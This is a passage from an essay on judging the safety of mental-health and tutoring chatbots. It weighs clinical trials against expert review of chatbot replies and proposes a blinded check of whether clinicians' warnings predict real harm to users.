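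Trials also tend to leave out the people most at risk. Hlynsson's team excluded people at significant risk of suicide, and McFadyen's excluded those who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others. Despite this screening, eleven of Hlynsson's participants reported suicidal thoughts on the final questionnaire about negative effects.

A clinician can recognise that a chatbot should not end a conversation when someone mentions self-harm before anyone has died as a result. Experts can also review thousands of messages, including replies to scripted versions of crises that no trial could ethically create. Requiring evidence of harm before acting on their judgement would leave users exposed to the danger in the meantime.

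But experts can miss things too. Google and Eedi report no harmful content and only five factual errors in the 3,617 drafts. After the trial, though, the tutors systematically reviewed only the 926 drafts they had edited or replaced, so the count would not include any errors they had overlooked in the other 2,691 during lessons. Other harms may not be visible in any single message. For example, each reassuring reply to an anxious user might seem kind, but months of them could make the user dependent on reassurance.

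Experts also disagree about how dangerous a reply is, as the psychiatrists in Jafari's study did when they scored replies about suicidal thoughts. This is less of a problem for a safety check than for a ranking. If one of three clinicians thinks a reply could get someone killed, a developer can investigate it without first settling who is right, because spending some time on a false alarm is better than missing a danger that could kill someone.

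Services could eventually check these judgements against real events without running a very large trial. When users come to serious harm, clinicians could read their earlier conversations mixed with those of similar users who did not, without knowing which were which. If the clinicians flagged the harmed users' conversations much more often, their warnings would have some proven value. Otherwise, the service would need to look for other warning signs.
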